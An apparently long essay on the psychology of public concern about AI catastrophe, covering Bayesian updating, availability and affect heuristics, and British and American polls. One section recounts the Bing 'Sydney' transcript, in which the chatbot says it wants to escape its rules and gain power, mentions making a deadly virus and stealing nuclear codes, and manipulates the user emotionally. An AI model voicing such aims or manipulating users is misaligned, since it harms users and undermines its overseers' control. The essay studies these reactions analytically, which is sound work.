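Suppose that in 2022 a woman gives a 5% chance to the idea that very capable AI is near, say within ten years. Then she tries ChatGPT. She thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing a chatbot this good by now if very capable AI is near, and a 20% chance if it is not. The evidence is therefore four times likelier if it is near. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief, tells her to multiply her odds by four:

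5 : 95 becomes 20 : 95

20 / (20 + 95) = 17.4%

Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises by less. If she thinks the chance is 10% when very capable AI is near and 1% when it is not, her overall estimate goes from about 1.5% to 2.6%.

She then has a hundred chats about recipes and spreadsheets. These are about equally likely whether or not very capable AI is near, so each one multiplies her odds by about 1 and her estimate stays at 17%. The result depends on that assumption. If she instead thought each chat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going visibly wrong when very capable AI is near, and no chance otherwise, a hundred harmless chats would lower her estimate to 16%, and a thousand would lower it to 7%.

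The effect of a frightening chat should fade as uneventful ones follow it. Under the learning rule that psychologists fit to repeated gambles, with φ (the weight given to the newest experience) at 0.1, thirty uneventful chats would reduce the effect to 4% of the original. Nobody has estimated φ for chatbots, so the speed is a guess. Carlsmith noticed that a feat he had expected to find alarming could feel ordinary once a machine achieved it, because he was still in the same apartment with the same back pain.

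People should therefore retain what they learned in 2023 even as the feelings from that year fade. Many people presumably both learned and felt something, so they could still think a catastrophe is as likely as they did then while worrying about it less. A pollster who asked only how worried they were would not see that their estimate of the likelihood had stayed the same.

The informational change can still be reversed. The woman should lower her 17% if progress stalls for several years. She might also treat polite, useful answers as evidence that companies can make AI behave as they intend, and so lower the 10% chance of catastrophe given very capable AI while keeping the 17% the same. Her worry would then decline because of evidence, but to an observer it would look much like a fright wearing off.

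The calculation also limits how much people should expect to change their minds. Carlsmith points out that if your beliefs are consistent, you should never think there is more than a 50% chance that one of your estimates will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The woman's estimate grew about 3.5 times, so beforehand she should have given a chatbot like ChatGPT no more than a 29% chance of appearing. In the numbers above, she gave it 23%. Someone who had followed the field and was nearly certain such a chatbot would appear had little to learn from trying it.

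Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of only about 8% if the systems do arrive. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were looking at such a system. For someone in his position, some of the alarm on meeting a new model corrects an old estimate that was too low, so that part should last even though the model itself was no surprise.

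### Reading the Bing transcript

In February 2023, Microsoft let a small group of testers use a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a newspaper column widely read that winter, Roose (2023) described two hours he spent with it on the night of Valentine's Day, after which he had trouble sleeping. Roose asked about the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and urged the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he pressed it, it mentioned making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and then a safety filter seemed to delete the message. Later it gave its name as Sydney, declared its love for him and insisted that he didn't love his wife.

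Few people could have had that conversation themselves, but anyone could read it, because the New York Times published the whole transcript, about 10,000 words. Following another person's encounter in such detail is vicarious experience. (Weber uses the phrase for statistical summaries of what has happened to other people, which are far less vivid.) As in first-hand experience, the reader sees events happen one by one and isn't given odds, but the reader can't choose the questions. Vicarious experience can also lead to first-hand experience. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he began testing the chatbot's limits after seeing screenshots of other people's conversations.

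The transcript contained some real information about capability, since it showed a machine keeping up a long, fluent and manipulative conversation. This surprised Microsoft too when Roose contacted the company before publication. The forum post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* based its alarm largely on Bing's answer to a tricky question, which someone else had asked and posted on Reddit. It concluded from the answer that the chatbot was extremely intelligent and probably ran on GPT-4.

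The dark wishes were much weaker evidence. Roose had asked for them, and a program trained on human writing might produce them whether or not later systems will have aims of their own. In the terms of the worked example, they multiply the odds by a number close to 1. Roose also reminded readers that Bing could talk about destructive acts but couldn't carry them out.

Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, came to a similar view from tweets and articles alone, since he had no access to the chatbot. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and he thought it posed no risk of global catastrophe. But he was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain its behaviour, while companies raced to build bigger systems without knowing what went on inside them. A reader can take this reason for concern from a transcript as easily as a user can from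 a chat, and it remains just as strong after the shock fades.

Karnofsky also expected the chatbot to become less strange, and warned that this might falsely reassure people. According to Roose, Microsoft limited conversations to 11 replies within days, then to five, before starting to relax the limit. The chatbot also stopped discussing its "feelings". Someone who tried it in late February and found it dull learned about Microsoft's new restrictions, but very little about what more capable systems will do.

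People could be frightened without believing that the chatbot meant any of it. Roose knew that such programs predict the next words in a sequence, and by daylight he was sure that Sydney was not sentient, but he still described a feeling of foreboding. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports the same reaction from O'Brien, a technology reporter whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. He understood roughly how it worked but was still unsettled. This unease is the part of the reaction that should fade.

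Readers also saw a very unusual conversation. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that the vast majority of chats were shorter and more focused. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 turned out like his. Someone who had 500 chats would have about a 5% chance of seeing one like it, but newspaper readers could see his without ever using a chatbot. Readers who never try one also don't have the dull chats that might make it less frightening, so they may stay frightened longer than regular users would.

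### Watching a demonstration or listening to an expert

Someone who watches a demonstration sees a capability too, but another person has picked the task. A company can make a weak system look strong by showing only the one success in fifty attempts, so a viewer should give the demonstration less weight than an answer to her own question. She may also react strongly to something she already knew was coming. In April 2023, Carlsmith opened a paper about 25 artificial agents that held a Valentine's Day party in a simulated environment like the one in the video game The Sims. When he looked at the picture, he felt more inclined to believe that we are living in a simulation. Months earlier, a friend had told him that such things were coming, and he had agreed. He considered his reaction a mistake because he had learned almost nothing new from the paper.

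An expert who changes their mind after using a model has learned from experience, but the public receives a description of that experience, usually without a probability. Fortune (2023) reported Geoffrey Hinton's BBC interview in early May, just after he announced that he had left Google. He did not think chatbots were more intelligent than people yet. But he said GPT-4 already knew far more than any person and could do simple reasoning, and he expected it to get better quite fast at the current rate of progress. Like the woman in the example, he inferred a future danger from a present capability.

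An expert's surprise can be more informative than a beginner's. Many people in 2022 had no clear idea of what a chatbot should be able to do, so it is hard to know how much to infer from their amazement. Yoshua Bengio had worked on the underlying methods for decades, so his expectations were better informed, and ChatGPT went against them. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post from August 2023, he wrote that for most of those years he had not thought about harmful uses of his research because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He also thought he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI.

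Bengio's reaction was partly emotional. Time calls it "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. But it did not fade during those months. In March he signed the pause letter. Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, published a statement about his decision. *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him saying that progress had sped up unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. This looks more like a changed belief than a passing fright, although GPT-4 had come out by then and may have renewed the shock.

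A listener can easily count this kind of evidence twice. Suppose the woman at 17% hears an expert say that ChatGPT changed his mind, and she treats this as another observation that is four times as likely if very capable AI is near. Her estimate would rise to 46%. But she has already tried ChatGPT herself, so her 17% already reflects some of what impressed the expert, and she should end up below 46%. If a second expert changes his mind because of the same model, she should raise her estimate by even less. And because she is relying partly on the experts' judgement, she should lower her estimate if they later decide that they overreacted, however she feels about chatbots by then.

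## Availability, or judging a risk by what comes to mind

When a pollster asks about AI, people may think of a chat with a capable machine, a frightening transcript or an expert's warning. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples come easily for some other reason, such as how we search our memories or how much newspapers cover them.

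In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people said most of them were more common as the first. It is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter, such as "ask".

### Counting examples and feeling that they come easily

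The definition covers at least two processes. People might judge by how many examples they can recall, or by how easy it feels to recall them. In another of the 1973 experiments, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women and thought it contained more men. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, pointed out that either process could explain this result. The famous names came to mind more easily, but people could also recall about 50% more of them, so they may have judged by the number they recalled.

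To separate ease of recall from the number of examples recalled, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Listing six was easy, but listing twelve was hard. Students who listed twelve assertive acts rated themselves less assertive (5.2 out of 10) than those who listed six (6.3), the opposite of what we would expect if people went by the number of examples. Those who listed unassertive acts rated themselves more assertive after twelve (6.2) than after six (5.2). The students seemed to reason that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be typical. The result was only marginally significant, but the same pattern was clearer in a second experiment with 158 students. In a third, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe, participants who could blame distracting music for the difficulty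 went by the number of examples instead.

This standard finding has not held up well in large studies. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. Journals' preference for positive results may have inflated that average by up to a third, and the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a project repeated several experiments on a large national sample and replicated all of them except the assertiveness study. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer then repeated that study with 661 people, more than sixteen times as many as in the first experiment, and found no effect on the ratings. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, also found no effect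 in two experiments on what people like, although their instructions changed how easy recall felt.

The feeling that examples come to mind easily is therefore a weak explanation for public concern about AI. There is stronger evidence that people are influenced by which examples they can recall, and much of it comes from research on deadly risks.

### What people think kills other people

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave people 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which of the two killed more Americans, and how many times more. The pairs came from a list of 41 causes, from botulism to heart disease. The participants were 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon. The researchers regarded the League members as some of the best-informed people in town.

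Both groups made large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew that strokes killed more. On average, the students thought accidents killed about 25 times as many people as strokes. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many as tornadoes. Suicide was about 30% more common than homicide, but fewer than a third of either group knew it was more common, and on average the students thought homicide was about five times as common as suicide.

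The researchers suspected that news coverage skewed people's estimates, so they counted the deaths that the local paper reported on 184 days in 1975. It reported 278 homicides, 29 suicides and no deaths from diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year. When a new group of students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause, they tended to give higher estimates for causes the paper often covered than for equally common causes it did not. The correlation between coverage and this error was a little under 0.6.

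That correlation does not prove that newspaper coverage caused the mistakes. Murders are dramatic, which makes them both newsworthy and memorable, so people might overestimate how common they are even without reading about them. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, also found that a rival explanation fitted people's judgements almost as well as recall did. Under this explanation, people have a fairly good sense of how often things happen, but their estimates drift towards the middle, so they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

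Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgements, and asked them not to let this happen. On 31 pairs, most of which earlier students had judged badly, they did no better than students who had not been warned. People who know that headlines exaggerate a danger may still not know how much to discount it.

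### Deaths in one's own circle

Lichtenstein and colleagues expected both the news and personal experience to matter, but a later comparison suggests that personal experience matters much more. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) tested two simple rules people might use to decide which of two dangers kills more. One is to pick the danger that has killed more people among your family, friends and acquaintances. The other is to pick the danger you dread more, a version of the affect heuristic (judging a risk by how it feels).

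In the first study, 33 students at the University of Basel compared 24 kinds of cancer in every possible pair. They also listed deaths from each cancer among people they knew and rated how dreadful each cancer was. For pairs where both recalled deaths and dread could be used to predict a choice, recalled deaths predicted 74.0% of the students' choices and dread predicted 54.4%, not much better than chance. In the second study, which used Lichtenstein's 41 causes of death, the figures were 81.5% and 76.7%.

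Pachur and colleagues also asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause, and asked some students which cause carried the higher risk of dying. On both questions, recall lost its lead and predicted answers about as well as dread. Judgements of how many people a danger kills therefore seem to depend on different things from judgements of how much it matters, which is one reason to keep judged likelihood separate from priority in polls about AI.

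Students in the second study could recall an average of 80 homicides from news, films and novels but only 0.2 from their own circle, yet counting the media cases made the recall rule worse at predicting their choices. There were still signs of media influence. The students couldn't recall any asthma deaths from the media, and their typical estimate was the same for asthma and homicide, although asthma killed more than twice as many people in Switzerland.

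The students in these studies were mostly young women. The studies also measured what the students remembered without changing it, so they can't show that memories caused the judgements. In the second study, recall favoured one cause of death over the other in only 29% of pairs. When it favoured neither, usually because the students knew nobody who had died of either cause, many of them seem to have relied on dread instead.

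Nobody knows anyone who died in an AI catastrophe, and no newspaper has reported one, so everyone who counts cases gets zero, whether they read about AI or use chatbots. If availability affects judgements of extinction risk, it must do so without past cases.

### Imagining something that has never happened

At the end of their 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested how people judge the probability of an event that seems so unusual that history is no guide. People try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they judge the event to be very unlikely. If they think of many stories, or of one that is especially compelling, they judge it to be probable. For example, Tversky and Kahneman thought that an accidental nuclear war would seem more likely to people after they had watched a film about one.

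Ease of imagining is the only form of availability that applies directly to extinction, but the 1973 paper did not test it. Its ten studies covered things that can be counted, such as words, and the authors called their discussion of unique events speculation. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), their better-known article, still listed scenarios alongside remembered examples.

Availability may help explain why very few people named AI as a likely cause of extinction, even though decades of films about murderous machines had made such a catastrophe, in one sense, easy to picture. One possible reason is that the films didn't show a believable way for one to begin in the present. In 2016, the machines people owned could barely hold a conversation. ChatGPT made a first step towards catastrophe easy to imagine, both for people who used it and for people who only heard about it.

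Tversky and Kahneman also expected people to imagine only the simplest stories, and to find it hard to think of others once they had a compelling one. After February 2023, the simplest story about AI was probably a chatbot that turns hostile, as Bing's seemed to do with Roose. That story is a poor guide to Bostrom's argument, in which the machine does what someone asked and has no hostility.

### How coverage and conversation feed each other

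People hear stories about the future from other people. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a fear can grow as it is passed on this way, a process they called an availability cascade. Someone voices a worry, and those who hear it find the danger easier to bring to mind and so more plausible. Some of them repeat it. Reporters cover it because people are talking about it, and the coverage prompts more talk.

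Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described two reasons why people join an availability cascade, in which talk about a danger makes it seem more likely and so prompts more talk. People who know little about the danger reasonably take others' alarm as a sign that it is real. People may also express a worry, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they want others to think well of them. Activists can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case. The danger may still be real, since a true warning can spread in the same way as a false one.

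A simple calculation shows how a cascade can enlarge an event and still die out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every 100 mentions of AI catastrophe, in print or in conversation, lead to 80 more. An open letter that produces 100 mentions then leads to another 80, then 64, then 51 and so on. The total is:

100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500

So the public hears five times as many mentions as the letter alone produced. But after ten rounds, mentions have fallen from 100 to about 11, and unless something new happens, people stop talking about the subject.

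Parts of this process were visible in spring 2023. The press release for the extinction statement cited an opinion poll. The statement made headlines, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that he wanted people "to be reassured" that the government was looking at the issue carefully. YouGov quoted both the statement and Sunak when it published its own poll, which gave journalists another story. Polls could therefore spread concern as well as measure it.

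Cascades make it very hard to separate experience from description. In the laboratory, one group presses buttons, another reads the odds, and the two groups don't communicate. In 2023, people shared screenshots of strange chatbot conversations, and some who saw them, like Roose, then tried the chatbot themselves. They had first-hand experience, but they went looking for something strange because of what others had described. Many readers also saw the same conversation in several places. If they later remembered several alarming reports but forgot that all of them were about one incident, they would overestimate how often chatbots behave like that.

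### Three British polls

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The results are the clearest sign that AI has become easier to name as a threat. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause rose over those 15 months. AI was still well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

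Over the same period, the share of people who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%. The simplest explanation is that AI came to mind more easily as an answer, though people didn't see more danger overall.

Availability fits this reading fairly well. A question about causes prompts people to think of stories, and in 2023 many had a new one about AI. A question about extinction in general doesn't mention AI, so people might answer it without thinking of AI. Naming a cause can change the answer a lot, as it did for nuclear weapons in the American poll from April 2023.

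When YouGov asked Americans the same question in August 2025, the percentages for all the causes added up to 208 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so the average person chose only about two. If Britons answered similarly, many had room to add AI without dropping another danger.

However, AI was on the list in all three years, at least if YouGov's wording stayed the same, so nobody had to think of it unaided, even in 2016. The change must have been in how believable it looked once people saw it there, which suggests that imagination mattered more than memory. Another YouGov survey from 2023 came closer to measuring what people think of unprompted. Only 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI were of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

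The steady 9–11% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It counts only people who call extinction likely, and someone's estimate can rise considerably without reaching that level. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction in his lifetime at 2%, with 0.1 points of that from AI, and in 2023 he raises the AI part to 0.5 points. AI might now be among his top three causes, but his total is only 2.4%, and he would still tell YouGov that extinction was unlikely. The polls therefore rule out a large rise in perceived danger among the public, but not a small one.

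The share of Britons who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. The first 17 points of that rise came before ChatGPT existed, so a burst of publicity in 2023 can't explain them. Between 2016 and 2022, the share naming AI as a cause of extinction rose by two points, but "threats" could also mean much smaller dangers than extinction.

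The British polls also cannot show whether people had learned something or were only repeating what was in the news. The woman in the earlier example, who sensibly raised her low estimate of catastrophe after trying ChatGPT, might have started naming AI too, and would still have called extinction unlikely. She has no reason to change her mind when coverage falls. But if availability caused most of the rise, the share of people naming AI should fall with coverage and rise again when coverage returns.

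## Affect, or judging a risk by how it feels

Memories of a danger usually bring a feeling with them. The Bing transcript was easy to remember and unsettling, so a reader who later judged AI to be dangerous may have relied on the memory, the feeling or both. Psychologists use the word affect for the sense that something is good or bad, and have found that it can influence how people respond to a danger even when they know the odds.

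### Risk as feelings

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that people assess how bad and how likely a danger is and, at the same time, react to it with feelings such as fear or dread. The two responses usually agree, but when they conflict, the feeling often decides what people do. Many people are afraid of flying although they know that a crash is very unlikely, and feel calm in a car, where an accident is more likely.

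Feelings about a risk can conflict with a calculation of it because feelings depend on things that hardly matter to the calculation, such as how vividly someone can picture the outcome. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes", although the second policy covers terrorism too.

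Feelings also respond weakly to probability. When volunteers waited for an electric shock, their heart rate and sweating depended on how strong they expected the shock to be, but not on the stated chance of getting it, unless that chance was zero. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that people said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. People said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a brief, painful shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

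If dread of AI catastrophe works the same way, it should jump when someone first accepts that the catastrophe could happen and grow little after that. Someone who had dismissed the idea and then gave it a 1% chance might already feel most of the fear they would ever feel. Raising the estimate to 10% would add little worry, and lowering it back to 1% would bring little relief. This prediction extrapolates from small shocks to the end of humanity.

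Some evidence that feelings guide choices comes from a card game that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Two of the four decks paid more per card but sometimes produced very large losses. Players with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss than other players did, and often went bankrupt. They also lacked the skin reaction that other players had before drawing a risky card, which suggests they felt less fear. The brain damage may have affected more than their fear, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it does show that people can know about a danger and still do little about it.

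### Liking something and thinking it safe

People can also judge a risk by using a feeling as a shortcut, which is called the affect heuristic. When asked how risky nuclear power is, they answer from their general impression of it, good or bad, and they use the same impression to judge how useful it is. Things they like should therefore seem both safe and useful, and things they dislike should seem dangerous and of little use. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that in reality riskier things probably tend to bring more benefit, because societies rarely tolerate something that is dangerous and brings little benefit.

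In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. The more beneficial a student thought something was, the less risky it usually seemed. Leaving out cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings, the average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others. We would expect a stronger negative correlation in the hurried group if people rely more on feelings when they hurry, but the difference was only borderline significant.

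The second experiment changed what people knew. At the University of Oregon, 219 students (213 by another count in the paper) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. Each student read about only one of high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, covered energy supply and economic growth but left out accidents and waste. Someone reasoning only from that text would have no grounds to change their risk rating.

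Many students changed the other rating anyway. The clearest figures are for the text on nuclear power's good safety record, which lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. But only half of the 657 readings moved the rating they were meant to move. Among those that did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

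Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change, across the three technologies, in the rating that the text did not mention.

| What people read | What they then re-rated | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
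| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |

Information about benefits alone therefore lowered judged risk by about six-tenths of a point. The last row doesn't fit the theory, because people who learned that a technology had few benefits should have liked it less and judged it riskier. The results suggest that a useful chatbot should make AI seem somewhat safer, but a disappointing one should not make AI seem more dangerous.

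Neither study shows that feelings caused the change. Efendic and colleagues point out that the texts might work through reasoning instead, or that people might hear "risky" as another word for "bad". They also mention later work in which recalled examples influenced judged risk more than affect did.

### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists have tried to work out what makes some dangers feel worse than others. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used what they called a psychometric approach, in which people rate many hazards on the same set of scales. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

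Participants rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. Four covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm by skill or care, how soon the harm follows and how new the risk is. Two covered how well scientists and the people exposed to the risk understand it. The other three covered whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

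Some of these scales measure nearly the same thing. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013 and calculated how closely the scales matched across the 30 hazards. Hazards that people dreaded also tended to seem fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and to kill many people at once (0.68). Hazards that scientists understood poorly also tended to be poorly understood by the people exposed to them (0.85). But whether a hazard killed many people at once was almost unrelated to how new it was.

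A technique called factor analysis uses this pattern to replace the nine scales with two dimensions:

rating on scale j ≈ a_j × D + b_j × U

D is the hazard's score for dread and U is its score for unknown risk. The loadings a_j and b_j measure how strongly scale j reflects each dimension. If everything is in standard units and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the correlation between scales j and k should be about a_j × a_k + b_j × b_k. The researcher looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data. For example, two scales that each had a loading of 0.85 on dread and 0 on unknown risk would have a correlation of about 0.72, close to the 0.75 between dread and fatality. The method only groups the scales, and the psychologists then named the groups.

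Nuclear power scores very high on dread. The table compares the 2013 ratings for nuclear power with those for X-rays, which also involve radiation, and for motor vehicles. The first five rows use the seven-point scales. For the last row, people gave the least risky of the 30 items a score of 10 and rated the others relative to it.

| | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
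| Controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Overall perceived risk | 64 | 20 | 50 |

People rated nuclear power the most dreaded and least controllable of all 30 items. They also rated it riskier than motor vehicles, although road accidents kill and injure far more people every year. In 1987, Paul Slovic published a map of 81 hazards, which Weber reproduces. Reactor accidents, nuclear fallout and nerve gas are at the far end of its dread dimension, and DNA technology is near the top of its unknown-risk dimension.

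These reputations can last a long time. Rankings of the 30 risks in 2013 correlated at 0.83 with those from 1978, even though the sample was small and the two studies surveyed different kinds of people.

The same research complicates the case for the affect heuristic. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between the average risk and average benefit ratings of the 30 items, and they report that the 1978 study found none either. In both studies, one group of people rated the risks and another rated the benefits, whereas the students in Finucane's study rated both. Part of the link between risk and benefit may therefore appear only when the same person answers both questions, as happens in many polls.

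### The chatbot and the catastrophe

An AI catastrophe should score very high on both dimensions. Nobody could opt out of it, it could kill almost everyone, and people might be unable to stop a system more capable than themselves. It would also be entirely new.

Researchers have often assumed this position instead of measuring it. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but they base this on theory and earlier work. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies the psychometric approach to the views of academic AI experts and the public, focusing on how people trade risks against benefits. *Scary Robots*, a British survey from before ChatGPT, provides more direct evidence on control. Respondents felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some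 attributed this to the power of companies or governments, and others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. Only two of the survey's eight stories about AI's future caused more excitement than concern.

Chatting with an AI system has almost the opposite profile. People choose to do it, can stop whenever they like, and don't expect to die from it. People dread nuclear power but not X-rays, though both involve radiation. Someone could similarly enjoy using a chatbot every day and still dread AI catastrophe.

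Which feeling prevails probably depends a lot on what people are thinking of when they answer. A regular user who is asked whether AI is risky may think of the chatbot that helped with a letter that morning. The chatbot's usefulness may matter much less if a pollster asks whether AI could end the human race, because that question brings the catastrophe to mind.

Finding a chatbot useful may improve someone's impression of AI, but it gives them no more say over what companies build next. If their dread comes mainly from that lack of control, pleasant conversations might do little to reduce it, while news that a system had ignored its operators could increase it immediately. A law that let governments stop dangerous projects might reduce dread more than a better chatbot would, if people believed the law would work. Nobody seems to have compared these effects directly.

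Surveys give some evidence of both feelings. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* describes one study in which people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while those who knew more about it saw greater risks. In another, people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except misinformation and unhelpful answers.

People can feel much worse about AI as a whole. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 41% of the public said they were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. But seven in ten were worried about its economic effects, so the fear may be largely about jobs.

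### How worry runs out

Weber suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Her main evidence came from an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5. If she is right, a war or a recession could reduce concern about AI catastrophe even if people learned nothing new about AI.

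Later evidence is more mixed. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their views of AI's risks. The groups that were more concerned about AI also rated road dangers such as speeding and drunk driving as more serious. We would expect the opposite if everyone had the same fixed amount of worry. But some people may worry more about everything, which could hide a trade-off within each person. The change in the farmers' answers is better evidence on whether there is such a trade-off, because it compares people with themselves, but it came from a single experiment with imaginary decisions.

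The University of Zurich reports that most people distinguish clearly between AI's immediate risks and a future threat to humanity, and are more concerned about the immediate risks. So even if warnings about extinction have drawn some worry away from immediate risks, most people still worry about those risks more.

Worry can also end too soon. Weber used the term "single action bias" for people's tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even if more steps would help. In the early 1990s, she found that farmers concerned about global warming might change how they farmed or priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. She compared worry to a warning flag that people take down once they have done something, whether or not it was the most effective step.

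A later study of farmers found a similar pattern. Those who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to have crop insurance (−0.47). But a farmer with a full grain store may need less insurance, so some of this could be sensible. The correlations also don't show that anyone's worry fell after the first precaution. If the bias does apply to AI, signing a petition or hearing that the government has set up a safety institute could calm people long before the danger changed much.

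### Belief without alarm

Many Americans say that AI is likely to wipe out humanity but don't treat it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

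These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both percentages uncertain, but thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little effect on whether voters treated it as a leading issue.

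Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This fits the idea of risk as feelings. These voters may believe in the danger without the fear that would make them act, like the card players who understood the game but did not react to the risky decks. Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

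But the title's "don't care" may be too strong, because a question about priorities doesn't measure fear. Someone could dread AI catastrophe and still put the cost of living and health care first, because those affect them now or because they think politicians can do more about them. Voters could choose only two issues, so AI could rank third for many of them without appearing in the results. In YouGov's American poll of April 2023, about as many people were concerned about AI ending the human race as thought it likely. That poll was three years older and used a different sample, but it suggests that many people who expect a catastrophe will also say they are worried about it.

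Another possibility is that many voters did not mean their answer about extinction. A voter faces no consequences for telling a pollster that humanity is likely to die out, and people who have never thought about the question may still pick an answer. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, similarly said of the poll's policy questions that people had not fully thought through what a universal basic income would involve, and she described public opinion on AI as still forming.

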